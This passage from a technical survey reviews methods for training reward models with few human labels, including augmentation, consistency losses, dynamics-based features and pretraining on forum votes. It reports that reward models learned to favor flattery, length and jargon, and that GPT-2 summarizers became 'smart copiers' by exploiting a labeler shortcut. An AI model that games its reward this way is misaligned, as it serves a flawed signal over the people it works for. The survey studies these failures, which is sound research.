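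| FixMatch | Predictions on a slightly altered copy | The model trains on a more strongly altered copy |
| Noisy Student | A teacher model's predictions | Only the student model trains on altered copies |

On two locomotion tasks, with 100 and 1,000 scripted labels, all four methods improved on PEBBLE, and the three consistency methods matched or beat pseudo-labeling. On two robot-arm tasks, opening a window with 400 labels and pressing a button with 2,000, the consistency methods did poorly. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, arguing that a small error matters more when a gripper has to touch an object in the right place.

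That explanation is only partly convincing. The altered copies in this test came from scaling the states by a factor between 0.995 and 1.005, not from cropping. For a gripper 60 centimeters from the origin, this shifts its position by at most 3 millimeters, which would seldom change a person's answer. The copies' labels may have been mostly right, and the consistency requirement may instead have made the reward model too insensitive to small differences in position. Kang and colleagues didn't count how many copies deserved a different label, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations. They also ran each method only three times per task.

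### Pushing predictions away from a tie

STRAPPER's penalty on uncertain predictions, which Kang and colleagues call peer regularization, changes the loss to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(\hat P(x),\tilde y\big)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(\hat P(x_1),\tilde y_2\big).$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss over human labels and pseudo-labels. The right-hand term, which is subtracted, is the loss between the model's prediction for one random pair, $x_1$, and the label of an unrelated pair, $\tilde y_2$. That label carries no information about $x_1$, so the model should not fit it, and subtracting the loss penalizes the model when it does.

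A short calculation shows the effect. Which clip comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so an unrelated label favors either clip with probability one half. If $\Delta$ is the predicted gap in favor of the clip that the label marks as better, the combined loss for that pair is on average

$$\log(1+e^{-\Delta})-\tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\log(1+e^{\Delta})\right]=-\frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

This loss keeps falling at the same rate once a prediction is right, whereas the ordinary loss flattens out. A correct prediction of 88% has a gradient of 0.5 instead of 0.12, so training keeps pushing it toward certainty. When a pseudo-label is 50%, the loss's two terms cancel, so the teacher model's mistaken ties no longer influence the student. A wrong label also has a gradient of size 0.5, compared with up to almost 1 under the ordinary loss.

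Liu and Guo (2019) introduced the term in *Peer Loss Functions* and proved that it lets a classifier learn from noisy labels without an estimate of how noisy they are. Their proof assumes that all examples with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabeled. Kang and colleagues argue that the errors in their pseudo-labels come from the training process and therefore don't depend on the data. The collision example suggests that the errors do depend on the data, since most crops of that pair have the wrong label, while crops of two uneventful clips have the right one. When most copies of a pair are mislabeled, the term makes the model confident in the wrong answer.

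STRAPPER combined this term with cropping. Kang and colleagues attribute its good results on robot-arm tasks to the term and its lower scores on locomotion tasks to reduced exploration. On the walking task, STRAPPER handled additional mistakes by the scripted teacher better than the other semi-supervised methods did, as expected given the limit on each wrong label's influence.

### Cuts that are meant to change the label

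Cutting a video short can also be useful because it changes the correct score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on videos that mostly showed real robots succeeding at their tasks. To create failures, they ended successful videos early and gave them lower scores on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, a robot told to put a mug in the sink might still be holding it in the last frame. They also kept some videos whole but changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then checked the new examples and discarded those whose scores didn't fit the scoring guide.

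The smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.845 points on test videos that people had checked when it was trained on all of these examples. The error was 1.075 without the shortened videos and 1.450 without any artificial failures. On test videos from a collection that already included real failures, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases, so the artificial failures helped mainly where real ones were missing.

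SURF assumes that trimming clips leaves their label unchanged, while *RoboReward* assumes that cutting a video changes its label. Both assumptions can hold because the labels measure different things. SURF's label records which of two clips is better, and it trims both by at most a quarter. *RoboReward*'s label grades how far the robot got by the end of one video. *ReWiND* (2025) also changes the label. It plays part of a successful video backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and trains the reward model to lower its score as the reversed part plays.

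### Rewording an answer

A paraphrase is the closest text equivalent of a slightly shifted clip. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the test answers in RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or changing the layout. Most of these changes should not affect which of two answers ranks higher, but leading reward models often changed their ranking. In the benchmark's math problems, the better answer always had its result in a box and the worse one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

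Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model in three ways on answers $y$ with human scores $s$. The standard way was to minimize $(\hat r(y)-s)^2$. For ordinary augmentation, they added the same loss for a paraphrase $\tilde y$, again with the score $s$. For consistency regularization, they instead added $\alpha(\hat r(y)-\hat r(\tilde y))^2$, which requires the two predictions to agree but doesn't use the human score. These were the accuracies on two parts of the test:

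| Training | Hard chat, original | Hard chat, altered | Safety, original | Safety, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| With paraphrased copies | 67.5% | 54.6% | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| With consistency regularization | 66.4% | 57.7% | 78.9% | 73.1% |

Consistency regularization roughly halved the drop on hard chat, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the alterations were of other kinds. It also lowered the score on the original questions by four points. On safety, the drop shrank only because the model scored lower on the original questions, and standard training still did better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because their training data had no examples about safety. They also note that a language model wrote the paraphrases, with no strict guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

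### Removing a bias with rewritten answers

Augmentation can also correct unintended preferences that a reward model learns from its labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features that may sway reward models: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to favor lists whether or not they improve the answer.

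To measure the effect of one feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, they differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

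The remedy uses labels that already exist. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. The assumption is that an answer people rejected would still lose with more jargon in it, which is usually safe. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied by feature:

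| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the training overcorrected for flattery and lists, because the reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery somewhat weaker.

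The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer. Suppose the chosen answer is worth 3, the rejected one is worth 1, and the reward model adds $w$ for jargon. The predicted gap on the altered pair is $2-w$. At $w=1$, the gradient has size 0.27 and lowers $w$. At $w=0$, the correct value, the gradient is still 0.12, so training on these pairs alone makes $w$ negative, and the model penalizes jargon instead of ignoring it. Pairs in which the chosen answer has the feature would raise $w$. For lists and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in 250 ordinary examples to limit such shifts.

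Someone must therefore find out which way the reward model is biased before using the method. The altered training pairs required no new human labels, but the test that revealed the biases took 300 judgments per feature.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to ignore unwanted features without listing them. A language model names the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The version with more of that quality is labeled as the better answer. To teach the reward model to ignore everything else, the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, a long and a short answer about volcanoes are equally useless to someone asking about taxes, so length shouldn't decide between them. Average accuracy on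 RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. However, the new labels depend on the language model's idea of quality, so the altered pairs don't cover qualities that people value but the model leaves out.

### Copies without any text

Writing new answers takes a lot of computing. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, skip the writing and alter the embedding instead, which is the list of numbers a language model computes for a prompt and answer. Their method, LENS, has four steps:

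1. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding into a short code and to reconstruct the embedding from it. An extra term in its training moves the codes of preferred and rejected answers apart.
2. The program adds Gaussian noise to the codes, keeps the most probable results and turns them back into embeddings.
3. It pairs the original and new embeddings of preferred answers with those of rejected ones.
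4. A small reward model trains on all these pairs.

The new embeddings correspond to no actual text, so nobody can read a copy and check its label. Tao and colleagues offer a theorem instead. Let $r^*$ be the best reward function this kind of model can represent, $e^+$ and $e^-$ the original embeddings, and $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ the new ones. With high probability,

$$r^*(\hat e^+)-r^*(\hat e^-)\ge r^*(e^+)-r^*(e^-)-O(\sigma\sqrt d)-O(\epsilon),$$

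where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ the length of the code and $\epsilon$ the reconstruction error. The label is safe if the original gap is larger than the two error terms. A pair that was nearly tied has no such protection.

They started from 1,000 human-labeled pairs and expanded them eightfold. For each test prompt, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a stronger reward model scored the pick. The average scores on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers and on a set of summaries were:

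| Method | Assistant answers, before | Assistant answers, after | Summaries, before | Summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, all weights trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from one normal distribution | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Adding noise directly gained almost nothing here, much as it failed on robot states. Adding it to the compressed code works better, probably because the autoencoder has learned how real answers differ and turns the altered code into something similar to a real answer. The amount of noise still matters. With a fourfold expansion, a noise variance of 0.01 scored 1.96, while 0.001 scored 1.63 and 1.0 scored 1.51. Making the new examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for text.

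The main results are averages of three runs. Another reward model scored the chosen answers, so the results don't show that people would prefer them. With 100 human labels, expanding the data fourfold with copies raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, well below the 1.43 achieved with 1,000 human labels and no copies.

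## Learning the reward model's features from unlabeled transitions

A transition is a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 transitions, while the replay buffer holds 500,000 by the end of a typical run. Training a model to predict the next state in these transitions doesn't require guessing how a person would label them, as pseudo-labeling does, because the buffer already contains the next state.

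A large network can learn from unlabeled transitions to turn each state and action into a list of numbers, or features, that predict what comes next. The few human labels are then needed only to fit a small layer that turns the features into a reward. Zhan and colleagues' bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of states, which suggests why this could save labels. However, the features reflect how the world changes, and they may not capture what a person cares about.

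### How REED works

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, add a prediction task to PEBBLE. They call the method REED, for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics:

1. One network encodes the current state and another encodes the action. A third combines the two into the features $z$.
2. A single linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from $z$. Because this layer is so simple, the useful information has to be in $z$ already.
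3. The program encodes the state that the agent actually reached, and adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to it.
4. The reward model uses the same $z$. Another linear layer turns it into a reward, which the program fits to the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The prediction task runs on the whole buffer before each set of questions, so the features cover the newest behavior when the program chooses what to ask.

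For the simulated walker, $z$ has 256 numbers, so the last layer has 257 weights, compared with about 140,000 in the layers below it. The labels can still change the features, though, because the published algorithm copies the shared weights into the reward model and then updates that model on the labels.

PEBBLE's reward network mixes state and action from the first layer, whereas REED encodes them separately. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier version of the REED work, explains why. A network that mixes them would need the next action to encode the next state. The policy chooses that action, so the reward would depend on the policy it is supposed to evaluate.

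REED has two versions with different losses. Write $y_{t+1}$ for the encoding of the true next state and $\hat y_{t+1}$ for the prediction, both compressed to a few numbers. The distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{distill}}=-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\,y_{t+1}),$$

which is lowest, at −1, when the two point in the same direction. Training treats $y_{t+1}$ as fixed and moves only the prediction. The contrastive loss also requires the prediction to fit its own next state better than predictions made for other transitions do:

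$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(\hat y_{t+1},y_{t+1})/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(\hat y_k,y_{t+1})/\tau\right)}.$$

The sum runs over other examples in the training batch. $\tau$ is 0.005, so when two cosines differ by 0.01, one term is 7.4 times as large as the other.

### Fifty labels against five hundred

According to Metcalf and colleagues, REED with 50 labels performs as well on three locomotion tasks as existing methods do with 500. Their scores give the agent's performance as a share of what it achieves with the true reward, averaged over all of training, so learning faster raises the score too. These are the averages of ten runs with a scripted teacher, using the better of REED's two versions for each task:

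| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Walker, from images | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Quadruped, from images | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Cheetah, from images | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

REED clearly improved on PEBBLE with 50 labels. The tenfold saving holds on all three tasks when the agent sees images, although the cheetah hardly learned to run at all. When the agent sees joint angles and speeds, it holds only for Quadruped. PEBBLE's scores at other budgets suggest that 50 labels with REED were worth about 200 without it on the cheetah, between 250 and 500 on the walker, and nearly 1,000 on Quadruped. (One table in the 2024 paper gives REED 0.31 on Quadruped and a rival 0.83, but the detailed results and the 2022 version both give REED 0.83.)

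To check whether some of the gain came simply from having an extra training task, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with matching an image to an altered copy of itself. With 50 labels, this scored 0.06 on the walker, no better than PEBBLE, and 0.43 on Quadruped. Predicting the next state therefore contributed more than matching images.

They also tested PEBBLE with separate encoders but no prediction task, and concluded that the new architecture made no meaningful difference. That conclusion fits the locomotion results but not the robot arm results. With 2,500 labels for pressing a button, PEBBLE scored 0.37, contrastive REED 0.49, and PEBBLE with separate encoders alone 0.58. For sweeping an object into place, the scores were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.33, respectively. At these label counts, the change in architecture can account for all of REED's gain on the arm.

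### Why one version collapsed

The distillation version failed on the robot arm when the agent saw numerical states instead of images. An encoder can reach the lowest possible distillation loss by giving every state the same encoding, because the prediction is then always right. This failure, called representation collapse, leaves no information in the features, so every step gets the same reward and the model predicts 50% for every pair of clips.

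Collapse is more likely when observations look alike. An arm moves a little at each step while the table and most of the objects stay still. If two successive states are (1, 0.10) and (1, 0.12), their cosine similarity is 0.9998, so a network that ignores the action and repeats the current state is already within 0.0002 of a perfect score. In the arm experiments, the average cosine similarity between observations in the buffer was 0.9 for numerical states and 0.7 for images. The image version didn't collapse. It also predicted five steps ahead instead of one on these tasks, because so little changes in one step.

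The contrastive loss penalizes a constant encoding. If all encodings are equal, each prediction matches its own next state no better than it matches the others, and with 100 others the loss is $\log 100\approx 4.6$. The contrastive version kept working on the arm, though its features may still have been poor. Metcalf and colleagues report that the networks can overfit the prediction task when the buffer contains many near-identical transitions.

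### A sound that moves nothing

REED assumes that people judge an action by its outcome, which Metcalf and colleagues consider likely. The assumption suits walking, where a leg's position matters because it affects where the body goes next.

Some tasks violate the assumption. Suppose a household robot has a loudspeaker, and each action includes a volume. The sound moves nothing, so the next state is the same at any volume. A parent with a sleeping baby always prefers the quieter clip. Predicting the next state doesn't require the encoder to keep the volume. If the encoder discards it, steps that differ only in volume have the same $z$, so the linear layer gives them the same reward. For two clips that differ only in volume, the model then predicts a 50% chance that the parent prefers the quieter one, no matter how many labels the parent gives.

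REED's labels can also change the encoder, so $z$ might encode the volume again. But the model would then have to learn both the feature and its weight from the labels, when the method was supposed to learn features from unlabeled transitions.

A loss chosen to prevent collapse may also affect whether the robot can easily learn about color. Suppose the parent wants the robot to use the blue mug and not the red one, which behaves exactly the same when handled. The distillation loss can be just as low if the encoder ignores color. Keeping color can help lower the contrastive loss, because when the current state has a blue mug, the model can rule out every candidate next state with a red one.

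### Distances counted in actions

In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023), the unlabeled data enters through two additional losses. One of them arranges the reward model's last layer of features, $e(s)$, by the number of actions between states. For two states at steps $i$ and $j$ of a recent trajectory, with $j$ later than $i$, it is

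$$\left(\lVert e(s_i)-e(s_j)\rVert^2-(j-i)\right)^2.$$

Two points on either side of a closed door may be 10 centimeters apart in space but 60 actions apart. Training with this loss puts their features far apart, so the reward model can easily give them different rewards. The loss uses only recent trajectories, because the number of steps between two states depends on the current policy.

The method assumes that states a few actions apart should have similar rewards, but a glass at the edge of a table violates this assumption. One action separates the standing glass from the falling one, so the loss sets the squared distance between their features to 1. If the last layer's weight vector has length 0.1, the rewards of these two states can differ by at most 0.1, while the rewards of two harmless positions 49 actions apart can differ by up to 0.7. The distance between features is also the same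 in both directions, so it doesn't reflect that one action can break the glass and no number of actions can repair it, even though people often care most about changes they can't undo.

The other loss assumes that the person would have preferred any trajectory nobody asked about. With $\tau$ for such a trajectory, $\tau_g$ for a preferred one and $\tau_b$ for a rejected one, it is

$$\max\left(0,\;d(\tau,\tau_g)-d(\tau,\tau_b)+m\right),$$

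where $d$ measures how far apart two trajectories' step-by-step rewards are and $m$ is a margin. This loss pulls the rewards of unlabeled behavior toward those of preferred behavior. Verma and colleagues call the assumption optimistic and the choice paternalistic. It is plausible late in training, when most of what the agent does is good. For a robot that has spent its exploration phase knocking over glasses, it raises the reward for knocking them over, apart from the few cases the person has already rejected.

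Because $d$ compares rewards step by step, it can also treat two clips as very different when the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally good. For example, two clips of the same gait, half a stride apart, might have rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The Bradley-Terry model compares only their totals, which are equal.

Even so, the combination worked well on the only two tasks Verma and colleagues tried. With up to 1,000 scripted labels on Quadruped, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while their method came close to the 980 achieved with the true reward. On the sweeping task, with up to 10,000 labels, their method succeeded almost every time. Each loss on its own also beat PEBBLE. The comparison with SURF relies on SURF's published results.

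### Starting from one constant

Verma and Kambhampati's remedy for uneven starting rewards also uses unlabeled states, though it teaches the network nothing about how the world changes. After 15 episodes of exploration, the program trains the reward model once to minimize

$$\sum_s|\hat r(s)-\epsilon|$$

over all visited states $s$, with $\epsilon=0.4$ in their test. Setting all the weights to zero gives equally flat rewards and results that vary little, but the agent then performed poorly. Hidden layers whose weights are all zero receive no gradient, which may be why.

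Giving every visited state the same reward assumes that the person is indifferent among those states until the labels show otherwise. The value of that constant can matter when episodes have different lengths. Suppose a robot earns 0.4 per step as it crosses a 7-by-7 grid from corner to corner, and the episode ends when it arrives. The direct route takes 12 steps and earns 4.8, while wandering for 50 steps earns 20. With a constant of −0.4, the direct route would be better. Labels on equally long clips can't correct this, as with any constant added to every step.

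### Credit for the moments that predict the future

Each label applies to a whole clip, so the reward model must infer which steps led to it. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer learns a weight for each step from the labels. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) derives the weights from unlabeled transitions instead.

Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from everything that came before it. It is a transformer, so for each prediction it computes attention weights that set how much each earlier state and action contributes. The program passes a labeled clip through the world model and averages these weights over the layers, which gives an importance $\alpha_t$ for each step. It then sets a target for each reward,

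$$r_t^{\text{target}}=\alpha_t\,\hat G,$$

where $\hat G$ is the total reward the model currently predicts for the clip. If the total is 4 and the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The squared difference between targets and predicted rewards joins the usual loss on the labels.

The reward model can't learn a task from these targets alone. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them perfectly, because the total and every target are then zero. When Verma and Metcalf made this part of the loss very large, the agent learned nothing.

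They tested the method on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. Averaged over training, it reached 66% of the success rate achieved with the true reward on the arm tasks and 59% of the return on locomotion. The reported gains of 20% and 15% match those over the average of four earlier methods. Over the best of the four, the gains are 18% and 7%. The method did best on all six arm tasks. In locomotion, the whole gain came from the cheetah, where it scored 0.51 and the best earlier method scored 0.46. SURF did better on the walker, 0.66 to 0.60, and PEBBLE matched it on the quadruped.

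The attention weights seem to contribute. When Verma and Metcalf gave every step an equal share of the total reward, the result was only slightly better than PEBBLE. Another variant, which added dynamics information to the features without redistributing any reward, performed between PEBBLE and the full method. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong labels did better than PEBBLE with no wrong labels. Adding SURF's pseudo-labels gave no meaningful further gain.

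Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method assumes states important to the world model are also important to people. Suppose a drone passes a bedroom window while delivering a parcel, and the person in the bedroom rejects the clip for that reason alone. The takeoff largely determines the path, so it might get an attention weight of 0.5, while the moment at the window adds little to the prediction and gets 0.02. If the clip's predicted total reward is −5, the target reward is −2.5 for the takeoff and −0.1 for the window, so the drone learns to avoid that kind of takeoff.

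The formula also gives all targets in a clip the same sign, however attention is distributed, because $\alpha_t$ is never negative. In the earlier example of the car that drives smoothly for nine steps and then hits a pedestrian, the total is −11, so every smooth step has a negative target even if the collision gets 90% of the attention. The model has to learn from other clips that smooth driving is good.

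Two other methods assign credit differently. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each step of a labeled clip by its similarity to steps in expert demonstrations. The demonstrations add human evidence about what matters, but someone has to provide them. If similar steps count for more, a blunder that no expert would make gets very little weight, even when it is the reason for the label. *PRIMT* (2025) gets its feedback from foundation models and adds altered trajectories and a loss meant to identify the steps that caused the outcome. Its rewards tracked progress on the task more closely than those of versions missing one or more of these additions.

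### One vector for the whole preference

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, take the division of labor further. Their method, FB-PbRL, learns features, policies and long-run predictions from unlabeled recordings, and then uses the labels to find a single vector $z$ that stands for the task. (This $z$ has a different meaning from REED's.)

In pretraining, the program learns features $B(s)$ for each state and a function $F$ such that $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ predicts how often the agent will visit $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for task $z$, with later visits counting less. It also learns a policy for each $z$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the long-run value of an action is simply $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The labels only have to determine $z$, usually a few hundred numbers. The predicted probability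 that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z^\top\left(B(\sigma^1)-B(\sigma^2)\right)}},$$

where $B(\sigma)$ is the average of the features over the clip. With fixed features, the loss is convex, so the search for $z$ can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

In practice, fixed features weren't enough. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 scripted labels each and five runs. These are the average returns for each group of four tasks:

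| Tasks | Best rival | Fixed features | Features also trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a corner | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Using the labels only to find one vector outperformed competing methods on the robot tasks, but it failed when a point had to reach a particular corner. The labels helped much more when they were also used to adjust the features. Cutting the budget to 200 labels lowered the full method's score on the Quadruped tasks by only about 10%. With labels from real people, the full method scored 70 and 89 on two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, compared with 76 and 75 for the better of two competing methods.

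Papers disagree about whether such features can express every possible preference. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that this kind of representation can in theory represent any reward function. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) discusses a related method with predefined features, which guarantees an optimal policy if the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that exact features need at least one dimension for each combination of state and action. A 7-by-7 grid with four moves needs 196 dimensions, and a robot with continuous joint angles needs infinitely many. With fewer, some reward functions lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted value of actions.

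The theoretical claim is therefore true only with an unlimited number of features. With any practical number, there are some preferences the features can't express, and the designers' loss and data determine which ones. For example, Yang and colleagues' experiments use features of the state alone, so no choice of $z$ could express the parent's dislike of the loudspeaker, which is part of the action.

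The data matters as much as the loss. The full method scored 927 when the point had to reach the top left corner, but 6 when it had to reach the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their exploration data, which covered some regions much less than others, and to the limited information in short clips.

*RENEW* (2026) uses human preferences to correct the world model. People compare two trajectories generated by the world model and pick the more plausible one, and each trajectory's log-probability under the model replaces its total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through walls, a person who judges only how well the agent solves the maze may prefer a trajectory that goes through a wall, because it is faster, and so reinforce the error. A person who judges whether the trajectory could really happen would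 reject it. Recorded transitions could supply the same information, so the method makes most sense where recording new ones is expensive or dangerous.

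## Starting the reward model from a pretrained network

REED and FB-PbRL learn their features from an agent's recorded movements. For text, a pretrained language model already provides useful features. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing to turn any passage into a list of numbers that helps predict the next word. To predict well, these numbers have to capture things readers also care about, such as whether a review is angry or a sentence follows from the one before. Developers therefore rarely train a text reward model from random weights. They take a language model, replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score, and train the result on human comparisons.

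### A score in place of the next word

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. When GPT-2 has read a text, it holds a list $h$ of 1,280 numbers for the last token. Its final layer normally turns $h$ into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. The new layer computes only

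$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $w$ a list of 1,280 random weights. At first the scores are meaningless, although the features in $h$ are not. Training on the human labels then adjusts both $w$ and the network below it. Most reward models for language still start this way.

People picked the best of four continuations, and the program minimized

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^4 e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

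where $y_b$ is the chosen one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss extended to four options. A choice among four carries up to 2 bits instead of 1, and the person has to read the prompt only once. The program made a single pass over the labels, because a network this large can easily memorize a few thousand answers.

The policy starts as a copy of the same language model, $\rho$. Its training reward includes a penalty for moving away from that model:

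$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

If the policy $\pi$ has become ten times as likely as $\rho$ to give an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by $2.3\beta$. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The penalty also covers qualities that the human labels leave out. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

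### Five thousand labels for style, sixty thousand for summaries

The style tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a positive or vividly descriptive way. People preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing. Increasing the number of labels to 20,000 added almost nothing, as people preferred the resulting model to the 5,000-label one only 52% and 53% of the time.

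GPT-2 probably already had features for sentiment, so the reward model mainly had to learn from the labels which features to use. Ziegler and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a network trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. In a separate test, a script chose continuations using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier's scores, a stricter standard than beating the original model.

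The summarization models, trained with 60,000 labels, became what the paper calls "smart copiers": they copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. People preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by humans, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is easy to verify, so some labelers may have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the reward model learned to value it.

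More labels of this kind would only have reinforced the same shortcut in the reward model. The labels were also noisy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

### Forum votes as a first round of training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a training stage between learning to predict words and learning from new human labels. This stage, called preference model pretraining, trains the network on comparisons that people have already made for other reasons. They used votes on answers from Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted.

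Afterward, they fine-tuned the network on as few as 500 or 5,000 labeled pairs, and the extra stage helped it learn more from these small sets. Training the network to classify texts as good or bad transferred better than training it to rank them, perhaps because the network has to unlearn a ranking based on one forum's votes when it moves to other data. They tested the network on held-out examples from the same datasets used for fine-tuning, which is easier than predicting new kinds of preferences.

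Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, enlarged this stage to 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. The program takes a forum question, draws two answers at random and subtracts the downvotes from the upvotes. An answer with 40 up and 5 down beats one with 12 up and none down, 35 to 12. To choose a forum, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. These were its accuracies, with those of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, for comparison:

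| Training data | Choices by chatbot users | Answers with a known solution | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% |

A network trained on votes about mathematics answers predicted chatbot users' choices as well as one trained on votes about all subjects. It must have learned something general from the mathematics votes, such as how to tell whether an answer addresses the question.

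The pretrained models were then fine-tuned on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human preferences. On many subtasks, accuracy was more than 5% higher than when fine-tuning started from the ordinary language model. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, and exceeded 10% on some subtasks. With 7,000 labels, there are more than 2,000 forum pairs for each label. Those pairs also contain human judgments, from unpaid voters who didn't know about the project.

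This training helped more with some preferences than with others. As training data grew, the models steadily got better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the question. On questions with a known solution, mainly the larger models improved. On subjective preferences, Wang and colleagues found no trend at any model size. They think this is because the models became more neutral about style as they trained, while some of the human and AI judges in those tests preferred longer or richer answers. A developer who wants the reward model to match one group's preferences would therefore still depend mostly on labels from that group.

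Votes can also favor answers for reasons other than quality. For example, an answer posted in the first hour has longer to collect votes than a better one posted the next week, and the network trains on the resulting label whether or not it reflects quality.

### Recognizing which model wrote a text

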